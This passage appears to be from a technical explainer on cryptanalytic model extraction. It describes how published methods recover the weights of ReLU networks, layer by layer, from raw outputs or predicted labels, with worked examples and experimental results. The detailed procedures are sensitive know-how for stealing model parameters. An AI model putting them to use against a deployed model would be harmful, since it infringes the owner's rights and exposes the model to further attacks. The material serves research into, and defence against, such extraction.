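Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons. They trained some on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and others on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The networks returned their raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. For MNIST, these are the shares of the 10,000 test images on which the copy and the original predicted the same digit:

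| Hidden neurons | Parameters (approx.) | Direct recovery | With partial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12,500 | 100% | – |
| 32 | 25,000 | 100% | – |
| 64 | 50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 100,000 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 256 | 200,000 | – | 99.95% |
| 512 | 400,000 | – | 99.31% |

Recovering a network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's on two test images. For one of the networks, the average error of the incoming weights was 0.0000009. Batina and colleagues had earlier recovered the weights of a similarly sized network from the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that ran it, with an average error of 0.0025.

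The results for CIFAR-10 were similar when the networks had the same number of parameters, as expected, because the method queries points on random lines and doesn't need realistic images. But the CIFAR-10 networks were only 29% to 46% accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can recover a network that does this task well.

Agreement on test labels is also a weak test of whether the recovered weights are accurate. Carlini and colleagues later applied the method to networks with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output, and looked for the largest difference in output between copy and original over all inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1. The outputs could differ by about 23, and the largest error in a weight was about 0.3. With their own refined method, the largest difference in output was about six billionths. The copies made with the older method were therefore not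 strictly functionally equivalent to the originals, even if copies like them agreed with the originals on every test label.

The average error can be tiny even when a few weights are badly wrong. Jagielski and colleagues traced these wrong weights to their slope measurements, about one in 10,000 of which was significantly off. A network with 32 hidden neurons has 25,088 incoming weights, so at this rate we would expect two or three wrong ones, and about ten with 128 neurons.

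A single wrong weight affects more than its own input, because the bias is calculated from the weights. Suppose we measured the first neuron's signature at (−1, −1) as (1, −0.4) instead of (1, −0.5). Setting the sum to zero at the critical point would then give a bias of 0.6 instead of 0.5. At (1, 0), the wrong weight has no effect because x₂ is zero, but the wrong bias changes the output from 9.5 to 10.1. In general, the error in the bias is the error in the weight times the value of that input at the critical point. This value can be large, because critical points can lie far outside the range of real images. Least squares then fits the output layer to the faulty hidden layer, which spreads the error further.

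Jagielski and colleagues repaired such copies by keeping the recovered incoming weights fixed and using ordinary training to learn a correction to each hidden neuron's bias and a new output layer. They trained the copy to match the original's outputs on a set of training data. For a network with 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs, this means learning only 128 corrections and 1,290 output parameters, while about 100,000 weights stay fixed. In their worst case, the copy of a 128-neuron network agreed with the original on only 80% of inputs before the repair and on 99.75% after it. That copy cannot be among the five behind the 99.98% average in the table, so a single attempt could go much worse than that average. The repair improves predictions on data like the training data, but someone reading the copy's weights would still find the wrong ones, because the repair does not correct them.

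### Why the method stops at one hidden layer

The search for critical points works on a network of any depth, but in a deeper network it returns points from all hidden layers mixed together. Jagielski and colleagues could not tell which layer a point belonged to, so they could not control the inputs of the corresponding neuron.

Even when an outsider knows which layer each neuron is in, they control a deeper neuron's inputs only indirectly, because those inputs are the outputs of other neurons. Suppose f is the sum going into a neuron in the second hidden layer. Where both first-layer neurons are active, increasing x₁ by 0.1 increases the first neuron's output by 0.2 and the second's by 0.1. The change of slope along x₁ then depends on both of the deeper neuron's incoming weights, and taking ratios no longer separates them.

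The last difficulty is that small numerical errors in the first layer's weights affect every slope measurement for the second layer. The second layer's weights are therefore less accurate than the first's, and the errors grow with each further layer.

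## How are the weights of a deep network recovered?

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues got past the first hidden layer by recovering one layer at a time. Once they had the first hidden layer, they could calculate its output and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer.

For each layer, the method first finds every neuron's signature and then which side of its boundary the neuron is active on. It assumes that the outsider knows the number of layers and neurons, can send any input, and receives the raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. Carlini and colleagues recovered networks with up to three hidden layers this way. Other researchers have since reached eight hidden layers, but only with eight neurons per layer. Their copies lack weights that matter on about a quarter of the inputs.

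### Sorting critical points by layer

We can turn the example network f into a deeper one by applying a ReLU to its output:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5).

F has two neurons, A and B, in its first hidden layer and one neuron, C, in its second. A search along random lines finds critical points of all three. Since we don't know which point belongs to which neuron, we treat every point as if it came from the first layer. We measure the change of slope along each input, divide by the first entry and calculate the bias, as in the previous section:

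| Critical point | Neuron (unknown to the outsider) | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | A | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| (−2, −3) | A | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | B | (1, 2) | −2 |
| (4, −1) | B | (1, 2) | −2 |
| (−0.75, 1.5) | C | (1, 2) | −2.25 |
| (1.625, 2) | C | (1, −1.75) | 1.875 |

A and B have straight boundaries, so each gives the same result at both of its points. The boundary of C is the V from the first section, and its two points lie on different arms, so they give different results. To recover the first layer, we keep the results that appear more than once and discard the rest. If each critical point is equally likely to belong to any of a network's N neurons, well over N log N critical points should be enough to find every neuron at least twice.

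Two points on the same arm of the V would also agree. Carlini and colleagues thought this very unlikely to happen, because different sets of neurons are usually active at two critical points of a deeper neuron. That assumption worked well enough for two or three hidden layers but caused problems in deeper networks.

After recovering the first layer, we can calculate its neurons' boundaries without querying the network. We then remove the critical points on those boundaries and repeat the procedure for the second layer.

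### The weights of a deeper neuron

Suppose we have recovered the outputs of the first layer as A = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) and B = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2). We now want the weights p and q with which C receives them. At C's critical point (1.625, 2), both A and B are active. A step of one unit along x₁ would change A by 1 and B by 1, and a step along x₂ would change them by −0.5 and 2. The measured changes of slope along these two directions are 4 and −7, so

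p + q = 4

−0.5p + 2q = −7.

The solution is p = 6 and q = −2. The original weights are 3 and −2, and p is twice the first because A was rescaled. C's sum must be zero at the critical point, where A outputs 1.125 and B outputs 3.625, so the bias is 7.25 − 6.75 = 0.5. In a larger network, an unknown factor from the later layers multiplies both measurements, so we get p and q only up to that factor.

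At C's other critical point, (−0.75, 1.5), A is inactive, so small steps change only B and give no information about p. In a larger network, about half of the neurons in the preceding layer are inactive at a typical critical point. Each point therefore gives only a partial signature, and Carlini and colleagues have to merge the partial signatures from several points.

As an example, take a neuron with five incoming weights and two partial signatures that we measured at different critical points:

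| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critical point | 1 | −2 | ? | ? | 4 |
| Another critical point | 0.5 | −1 | ? | 1.5 | ? |
| Merged | 1 | −2 | ? | 3 | 4 |

The ratio of the first two weights is −2 in both rows, so the points may belong to the same neuron. If we double the second row, the shared entries become equal and we can fill in weight 4. If the ratios had differed, the points would have belonged to different neurons. The check needs at least two shared entries, because we can always rescale two rows to agree on one. In practice, Carlini and colleagues require more than two shared entries and allow differences of up to 0.00001 for rounding.

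Weight 3 is still missing. To find it, we need a critical point of the same neuron at which the third neuron of the preceding layer is active. Random lines could take a very long time to hit one. Carlini and colleagues instead start from a known critical point and follow the neuron's boundary. They can calculate from the recovered layers where it will next meet an earlier neuron's boundary. The boundary they are following bends there, so they search around the meeting point for where it continues. At each step they compare 1,000 random directions along the boundary and take the one that brings them closest to switching a neuron they still need.

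### Keeping the errors small

Measuring slopes as differences between rounded outputs gives the first layer's weights to about 20 binary digits, an error of about one in a million. In the second layer, the error grows to about one in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues found that this error can make recovery of the third layer fail completely, because the calculated inputs to that layer are too far from the real ones.

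They therefore refine each layer before starting the next. They use the approximate weights to calculate points that should lie on a neuron's boundary, then search a short line through each one for the true critical point nearby. There, the neuron's sum is exactly zero, which gives one linear equation for its weights and bias. With enough of these equations, they can solve for the weights again, this time without measuring any slopes. The error falls from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or less, a factor of about a million or more.

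Sometimes the short line crosses another neuron's boundary instead. To make this less likely, Carlini and colleagues use a line so short that about half of the searches find nothing. They also fit the equations with a method that tolerates a few wrong points. If the new weights are no better, they keep the old ones.

These are their results for three networks with one output each:

| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Weights | Largest error in a weight | Bound on the error in the output |
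|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm failed on the first of these networks in all ten attempts. The network with three hidden layers has by far the largest errors, even after refinement.

### Finding the active side by trial

For a network with one hidden layer, we tested a neuron's active side by moving in a direction that changed only its sum. In a deeper layer, we first have to find an input that produces the required change in the preceding layer's outputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate such an input from the recovered layers, which is possible if the layers narrow fast enough. Making each layer slightly smaller than the one before isn't enough, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and inactive neurons don't respond to small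 changes. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, say each layer can have at most roughly half as many neurons as the one before.

If the layers don't narrow enough, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs for the current layer. They follow the boundary of a neuron in the next layer to collect critical points, where that neuron's sum is zero. A single set of weights and a bias must therefore fit all the points if the signs are right, and almost certainly none will if any sign is wrong. For the last hidden layer, they can check directly whether some output layer reproduces the network's outputs.

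The number of queries stays small because every combination uses the same critical points, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

### Finding the active side in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

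For the early layers, they solve a system of equations. Only active neurons contribute to the slope of the output. Suppose that in the original network f we have recovered neuron B the wrong way round, as ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2). At (1, 0), the slope of f is (6, −3). We write it as a combination of the two neurons' recovered weights with unknown coefficients a and b:

a(1, −0.5) + b(−1, −2) = (6, −3).

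The solution is a = 6 and b = 0, so B is inactive at (1, 0). But our recovered version of B has the sum −1 + 2 = 1 there and would be active, so we have to flip its sign. One system of equations gives the signs of a whole layer, and for 256 neurons it takes 257 queries.

The method needs as many independent directions of change as the layer has neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured how many remain in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. On average, an outsider could vary the first layer's outputs in 127 independent directions, the second layer's in 80, and those of the fourth and later layers in about 68. The number levels off because each layer mixes the remaining directions before its own ReLUs remove some. The second layer is still manageable because the outsider can look for an input that activates every neuron in the first, but from the third layer on there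 are too few equations to determine the weights.

For most of the later layers, they use a method they call the neuron wiggle. From a critical point of the neuron, they take a small step in the direction that changes its sum the most, and another from the same point in the opposite direction. On the inactive side, the ReLU blocks the neuron's change, so the output should change more on the active side. In a wide layer, most other neurons' weights are nearly perpendicular to this neuron's, so the steps affect each of them much less.

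But the other neurons' combined effect can still make the test give the wrong answer. For example, suppose a step towards the active side changes the output by 3 through the target neuron and by −2 through all the others, for a total of 1. A step towards the inactive side then changes the output by 2, so the test gives the wrong side. When the two effects have opposite signs, the test is right only if the target's effect is more than twice as large as the others' combined effect. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 200 critical points per neuron and take a majority vote. Their measure of confidence is the share of points that agree with the majority.

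Repetition helps because different later neurons are active at different points, which changes how strongly each neuron affects the output. The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so the vote may be wrong for a neuron with a small outgoing weight, however many times we repeat the test. But each outgoing weight in this layer is fixed, and we can calculate it from the change of slope at the neuron's boundary. For any input, we can also calculate what the neuron would output in each orientation, one of which always gives zero. The network's output is then a linear function of the unknown orientations, so we can find them all by solving equations from slightly more inputs than there are neurons.

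### Thirty minutes for 2,048 signs

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their methods on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. It has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, and it classifies 52% of test images correctly. The method of Carlini and colleagues would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs in each layer. The new methods would take an estimated 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, based on the measured time per neuron and assuming that the neurons in a layer are processed in parallel. As a check, Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the wiggle on all eight layers. It got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, and its confidence was low for all 10.

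However, the experiment assumed that the signatures were already known, so the 30 minutes covers only the recovery of one bit per neuron. It left the other 1.25 million numbers to the method of Carlini and colleagues, which nobody had run on a network this deep.

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined signature recovery with sign recovery in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and timed both. For the second layer of a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, they estimated that an exhaustive search for the signs would take about two months. The wiggle took 6.5 seconds, and their version of it, which uses 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200, took half a second. Finding the same layer's signatures took about 40 seconds, so sign recovery was no longer the bottleneck. In larger networks, sign recovery took as little as 0.002% of the total time.

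Foerster and colleagues also found that using more critical points doesn't correct the wrong signs, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected it to. The confidence settles after about ten points, and for many networks the number of correct signs stops rising by 25. Some neurons are hard because other neurons in their layer have very similar weights, so no step affects one without the others. When Foerster and colleagues made the weights of two such neurons more similar to their neighbours' weights, the wiggle gave the wrong sign with high confidence. It gave the right sign when they made the weights less similar.

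A few wrong signs can make the copy much less faithful to the original. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer lowered the copy's score, measured against the original, to 94.5%, and five lowered it to between 55% and 68%. When a network is recovered layer by layer, even one wrong sign makes the recovery of the next layer's signatures fail. Foerster and colleagues use this failure to find the correct signs. They start recovering the next layer with every combination of signs for the low-confidence neurons and stop the runs that produce errors. This works, and it takes at most 1,024 runs per layer because they never had more than ten such neurons in a layer. However, the number of runs doubles with each additional uncertain neuron.

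Signature recovery was slow and erratic on trained networks. Foerster and colleagues say that all earlier tests of the full method used networks trained on random data. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took about two minutes after training on random data, but 8 or 77 minutes after training on MNIST digits, depending on the random seed used in training. Trained networks have many neurons that are rarely active, and inputs that switch them are hard to find. The results also depend on luck in the search. For one MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the researchers recovered the second layer four times with different random seeds. One run took 54 seconds and got all 16 neurons right. The other three took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong.

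In a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they found 6 of the fourth layer's neurons before giving up on that layer after 36 hours. They also tried the eighth layer and found none of its neurons.

### Why signatures fail in deeper layers

Time was only part of the reason for the failure at the fourth layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) showed that the older method also gives wrong answers in deep networks, and they identified two main causes.

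One problem is a shortage of equations. Suppose three neurons are active in the layer before our target neuron, but only two are active in the layer before that. Every change we make has to pass through those two neurons, so we can vary the outputs of the three in only two independent directions. This gives us two independent equations for three weights. Infinitely many solutions satisfy them, and the older method returns a wrong one. The deeper the layer, the more likely that some earlier layer has too few active neurons. In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution.

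Liu and colleagues keep all the solutions for each critical point and look for a solution that two points share. If the points belong to the same neuron, its true signature solves both sets of equations. Points of different neurons could also share a solution by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore combine two points only if they have more active neurons in common than there are unknowns, because equations from different neurons would then almost certainly contradict each other. With this change, at least 90% of the critical points in the target layer became usable.

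The shortage arises because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies them by a small factor instead, so changes in them still affect the output. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared the two on synthetic networks in *Extraction meets Distillation*. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The comparison shows how much harder ReLU makes the problem, but it doesn't show what an outsider could recover, because the researchers had access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights.

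The other cause is the coincidence that Carlini and colleagues had dismissed. In the network F, the points (−0.75, 1.5) and (−2.75, 2.5) are both on the left arm of C's boundary and give the same weights (1, 2) and bias −2.25, so they look like two points of a first-layer neuron. In general, two critical points of a deeper neuron can agree if the same neurons are active at both points in all the layers between. This is common in narrow networks, which have few activation patterns. The older method treated each group of agreeing points as a neuron of the target layer, so it wrongly included deeper neurons.

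Many of these false neurons can be detected because their boundaries bend. From the two points above, we would predict that every point on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.25 is critical, including (1, 0.625). But F has no critical point there, because C's boundary bends away from the line at the boundary of A. Liu and colleagues check 100 predicted points for every candidate. If even one is not critical and the recovered layers cannot explain why, the candidate belongs to a deeper layer. Some false neurons pass this check because none of the checked points lies beyond a bend. To remove these, Liu and colleagues discard groups that are small, have many missing weights or often merge with points already known to belong to deeper layers.

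Such filters can also reject a real neuron. If only one neuron of the target layer is active at some deeper critical point, that point gives the active neuron's weights. This happens in F, where C's left arm gives (1, 2), the same weights as B. Liu and colleagues encountered two such cases and added a check for them.

In wide networks, the coincidences almost disappear. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues found 189 groups of more than two agreeing points, and only three of these groups came from the wrong layer. But comparing the points with one another is very slow in wide networks, because the work grows at least with the square of the number of points.

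Liu and colleagues also improved sign recovery by combining the wiggle with the system of equations. If the wiggle shows with high confidence that a neuron is inactive at some input, its coefficient there is zero and drops out of the equations. Once enough coefficients drop out, the equations determine the remaining signs. Further equations come from nearby regions where the same later neurons are active. On the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone found all the signs in two of the seven layers tested, while the combination found them all in every layer. On a CIFAR-10 network of the size that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used, the wiggle made 15 mistakes and the combination made none. In both tests, Liu and colleagues assumed that they already had the preceding layers.

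### How much of an eight-layer network comes back

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed nothing beyond the architecture and recovered three trained networks from raw outputs alone. Each has eight hidden layers:

| Network | Weights recovered, whole network | Lowest share in a hidden layer | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | 99.90% | 90% | 73% | 19.5 hours |
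| MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | 99.68% | 85% | 75% | 1.8 hours |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per layer | stopped at layer 7 | 76% | – | – |

The shares count only weights that can affect the output somewhere in the region searched, a box with inputs from −1,000 to 1,000. The figures for the whole network overstate how well the later layers are recovered, because the first layer's weights are the easiest to recover. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 24,576 weights, about 98% of the total.

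Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs in the box for which the output does not depend on any missing weight. Coverage is only about three quarters for the two networks they completed. The copies are accurate on those inputs, with a relative error in the output of at most 0.0004 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.00003 for the MNIST network. The box is far larger than the range of real images, so coverage does not measure how often a copy would be wrong on images. But the uncovered quarter is a serious gap for someone looking for unusual behaviour away from the test data.

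A few weights account for much of it. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, one missing weight connects two neurons that are active together on 23% of the inputs. One of them is active on 98% of the inputs, so its boundary is hard to find. More queries would probably help in this case.

They don't help with what Liu and colleagues call unreachable weights. The method measures a neuron's weights only at that neuron's critical points, so if an earlier neuron is inactive at all of them, the method can't measure the weight between the two. Yet both neurons may be active together elsewhere, and then the weight affects the output. One such weight in the seventh layer of the smaller MNIST network matters on 11% of the inputs. The outputs contain information about an unreachable weight, unlike a weight hidden by the symmetries described earlier, but the method doesn't take measurements where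 the weight has an effect. Ito and colleagues also ran into unreachable weights when they recovered networks from labels alone.

Rounding errors stopped the recovery of the wider MNIST network. In the seventh layer, Liu and colleagues found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and these were too imprecise to find the signs. When they used the correct weights for the preceding layers, they recovered at least 93% of the weights in each of the network's deeper layers. So errors still build up from one layer to the next, despite refinement and a rescaling step that made the third layer's partial signatures about ten times as precise in one test.

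### Faster sorting and more accurate signatures

All of these methods measure a signature at every critical point and only then determine which points belong to the target layer. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (2026), Duan and Tang sort the points first, by searching along three parallel lines in the same plane. Within a plane, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line, so the points where it crosses the three lines are collinear. The crossing points of a bent boundary usually aren't. In the network F, B's boundary crosses the vertical lines x₁ = −1, 0 and 1 at heights 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which are evenly spaced, so the points are collinear. C's boundary crosses them at about 1.63, 1.13 and 1.64, which are not evenly spaced, so C can't be in the first layer.

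Duan and Tang extend the idea to the second layer for networks with more inputs than first-layer neurons. They search where all first-layer neurons are active, so that second-layer boundaries are straight too. On an MNIST-sized network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, their method recovered the first layer's signatures in 1.7% of the time existing methods took, and the second layer's in 3.7%. These are the easiest layers, and the results don't extend to the deeper layers where Liu and colleagues had difficulties.

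Defences have also started to target the grouping of signatures by agreement. One of them, TraintoDefend, changes how similar a network's weights are to one another. In response, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) proposes a new way to group the signatures.

Rounding errors limit how deep recovery can go, so more accurate signatures would help. Abad and colleagues get them by using outputs that earlier methods discarded. A classifier with ten classes returns ten raw outputs for each query, but Carlini and colleagues use only one. Suppose the example network f had a second output, in which neuron A has the outgoing weight −1.5 instead of 3. At A's boundary, the slope of the first output changes by (6, −3) and that of the second by (−3, 1.5). Both are multiples of A's incoming weights, (2, −1), so dividing each by its first entry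 gives (1, −0.5). With rounding errors, the two results would differ slightly. Abad and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the single direction that best fits the slope changes of all the outputs. This takes no extra queries, and the gain in accuracy was clearest for networks that calculate with 32-bit numbers.

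## Can weights be recovered when only the predicted label is shown?

Labels are enough to recover the weights in principle, as long as each neuron bends the decision boundary in at least two places. Someone who sees only labels can find only the decision boundary, where the label changes. The boundary's shape depends on the weights, because it is flat inside each linear region and can bend only where a neuron switches. So far, the largest trained networks that researchers have recovered from labels alone, without using the true weights, have 96 hidden neurons.

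### What a bend reveals

Points on the boundary are easy to find by bisection. In the example network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5,

the label is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (0, 2), so the boundary crosses the line between them. The midpoint (0, 1) has label 1, so we continue in the upper half. The next midpoint, (0, 1.5), has label 0, and so on until we close in on (0, 1.125). Each query halves the interval, so 40 queries locate the crossing to within about two trillionths.

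A second crossing nearby gives the direction of the boundary. At x₁ = −0.1, the boundary is at x₂ = 1.175, so x₂ falls by 0.05 along the boundary when x₁ rises by 0.1. The boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is therefore a multiple of (1, 2). In a network with more inputs, we repeat this search for each additional input.

If we extend this line to the right, it eventually leaves the boundary. At (0.25, 1), for example, the label is 1 on both sides of the line, so the boundary must have bent before that point. After the bend, the boundary follows a second line, whose normal is a multiple of (4, −7). The two lines meet at (0.05, 1.1), which must be a critical point of some neuron.

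With raw outputs, this one bend would be enough, because the slopes (−2, −4) and (4, −7) differ by a multiple of the first neuron's incoming weights, (2, −1). Labels give only the directions of the two slopes. We know that f is positive below the boundary, so the slope on the left is some positive multiple of (−1, −2) and the slope on the right is some positive multiple of (4, −7). The overall scale doesn't matter, so we can take (4, −7) for the right. The answer then depends on what we assume for the left:

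| Assumed slope on the left | Change of slope | Neuron boundary through the bend |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | (5, −5) | x₂ = x₁ + 1.05 |
| (−2, −4) | (6, −3) | x₂ = 2x₁ + 1 |
| (−3.5, −7) | (7.5, 0) | x₁ = 0.05 |

The second row is the true one, but no number of label queries could establish this. The network

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(5x₁ − 5x₂ + 5.25) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.25

has the neuron boundary from the first row and gives the same label as f on every input.

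To settle the question, we need a second bend caused by the same neuron, but the boundary of f has only one. Suppose the network had a third class whose boundary bent at (1, 3) because of the first neuron. The line through (0.05, 1.1) and (1, 3) is x₂ = 2x₁ + 1, which gives the neuron's signature.

With many inputs, a single bend tells us almost everything about a neuron in the first layer. Its incoming weights are a combination of the two normals at the bend, so the only thing missing is the proportion in which to mix them. Here are two bends of one neuron in a network with four inputs:

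| | Normal on one side | Normal on the other side | A combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bend | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (6, −2, 2, 0) | (4, −2, 0, 0) |
| Second bend | (0, 3, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 0, 0) |

Up to scaling, (2, −1, 0, 0) is the only vector that is a linear combination of the normals in each pair, so it must be the neuron's incoming weights. If the bends had come from different neurons, the two pairs would almost certainly have had no such vector in common, so we can also use this calculation to tell which bends come from the same neuron.

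### A search that works for four neurons

Chen and colleagues published the first label-only method in 2024. It uses flat pieces of the boundary rather than bends, choosing pieces where a suitable set of neurons is active. On the left arm of the V, for instance, only the second neuron is active, so the normal there, (1, 2), gives that neuron's incoming weights directly. The method needs one boundary point where all neurons are active and, for every neuron, another where only that neuron in its layer is active. The example network has no such point for its first neuron, because f is at least 0.5 wherever only that neuron is active. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the points they need may not exist.

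Even if the points exist, labels don't show which neurons are active at them. Chen and colleagues therefore try every way of matching their collected points to the required activation patterns. Each attempt produces a candidate network, and they keep the one that agrees best with the original on random inputs. With n neurons in k hidden layers, the computing time grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k). This comes to about eight million steps for four neurons in one layer and about 3 × 10³⁴ for ten.

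In Chen and colleagues' analysis of their method, the number of queries doubles with each additional neuron, because they have to collect enough points to cover the possible activation patterns. But Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) describe this number as polynomial in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*.

The tests covered networks with one output and two to four hidden neurons. One of them had 100,489 parameters, but only because it had 25,120 inputs. As in the 2020 work on raw outputs, Chen and colleagues assumed a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. They also recovered ten networks with two hidden neurons each, trained to distinguish two digits or two kinds of object. With the most precise bisection, no weight was off by more than about 0.0001. Making the bisection 100 times as precise took only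 about 16% more queries. For the network that distinguished 2s from 3s, this reduced the largest error from 0.0045 to 0.00003.

### Following the boundary from bend to bend

Carlini and colleagues avoid the search over activation patterns by using bends. They start at a point on the boundary and follow it in a straight line until the boundary bends away from the line. They then return to the boundary just past the bend, measure the normals on both sides of the bend, and repeat this elsewhere. Each group of bends that share a direction, as in the four-input example, gives one signature.

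In deeper layers, as with raw outputs, each bend gives only part of a neuron's signature, so recovering the whole signature takes several bends. In the experiment, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers. Some neurons in the later layers, however, received inputs from neurons that were hardly ever active, so finding the last weights there could take millions of bends.

To find a neuron's active side, Carlini and colleagues start at a bend the neuron causes in the boundary, walk along the boundary in both directions, and measure the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. As in the neuron wiggle, the effect on later layers tends to be larger on the active side, so later neurons tend to switch sooner there. The side with the shorter distance therefore gets a vote. A single vote is unreliable, and if only 55% of votes are right, it takes about 1,000 of them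 to reach 99% confidence.

The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 52% accuracy. The classifier has 3,072 inputs, four hidden layers with 832 neurons in total, and 935,370 parameters, 84% of which are in the first layer. Recovering the weights, usually to 18 or more binary digits, took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPUs. Finding the neurons' signs took an estimated 8.5 hours. All 832 signs were correct, though 13 neurons needed a second run.

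However, the experiment relied heavily on the true weights. For each layer, Carlini and colleagues assumed they had already recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the normals from the weights instead of finding them by bisection. They also didn't count the time for grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks because it requires comparing about a million bends with one another. For sign recovery, they took the bends and normals as given. The experiment shows that each step works on a network of this size if its inputs are accurate enough, but not that labels can provide such accurate inputs. Carlini and colleagues leave a complete recovery from labels to future work.

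The walk along the boundary is especially sensitive to errors. Ito and colleagues explain that a slightly wrong normal makes the walk drift off the boundary, which looks just like a bend. Large steps may skip over a real bend, while small ones take too many queries. After each bend caused by an earlier layer, the outsider has to measure a new normal right next to the old piece of boundary, where it is hard to measure accurately. A later version of Carlini and colleagues' paper includes a complete recovery from labels, but Ito and colleagues point out that it used an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

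### Neurons that hardly ever switch

Carlini and colleagues say that their method needs only polynomially many queries, meaning the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this for deep networks. The method can recover a neuron only if it finds bends where that neuron switches, so it relies on every neuron switching reasonably often.

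To test the assumption, they trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The networks were 94.7% and 84.8% accurate, respectively. In each layer, they found the neuron that was least often active on random inputs and the one that was least often inactive. The probability that the first was active and the probability that the second was inactive both shrank exponentially with depth.

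The number of queries needed to find a neuron's bend depends on how often the neuron is active. If it is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). In the tenth layer, each neuron's share of the bends was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that is inactive on one input in a million would switch between only about one in 500,000 pairs of inputs. If p(1 − p) falls exponentially with depth, the number of queries needed to find a bend grows exponentially.

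Missing a neuron that is almost always inactive does little harm because its output is nearly always zero, but missing one that is almost always active can make us recover the next layer incorrectly. In the network F from the previous section, neuron C receives the outputs of A and B. The normal on one arm of C's boundary is (4, −7). If we had missed A, this normal would have to be a multiple of B's incoming weights, (1, 2), which it is not. In a wide layer, the other neurons can partly compensate for the missing one, so we get a signature that looks plausible but is wrong.

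Ito and colleagues measured this error by leaving out one neuron in the ninth layer that was almost always active and recovering signatures in the tenth. The error fell as they used more bends, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an outsider can't choose the width. They also derived a bound on the error that closely matched the measurements. The bound implies that the error vanishes only in special cases, for instance when the missing neuron's output varies independently of the rest of the target neuron's sum.

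I think both groups' results can be right, because they concern different networks. Carlini and colleagues' claim holds if every neuron switches often enough. They expected this of normally trained networks, but tested the claim with only four hidden layers. Ito and colleagues found that much deeper trained networks can violate the condition. But they measured how often random inputs switch a neuron, so their experiments don't prove that every label-only method takes exponentially many queries. A method that steers inputs towards a rare switch might need fewer.

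### Recovering an always-active neuron from the next layer

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. An always-active neuron contributes only a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so that function must appear in the sums of the next layer. In the recovered version of F, the sum going into C is

6A − 2B + 0.5, where A = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5).

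If A were active on every input, we could drop its ReLU and write the sum as

6x₁ − 3x₂ − 2B + 3.5.

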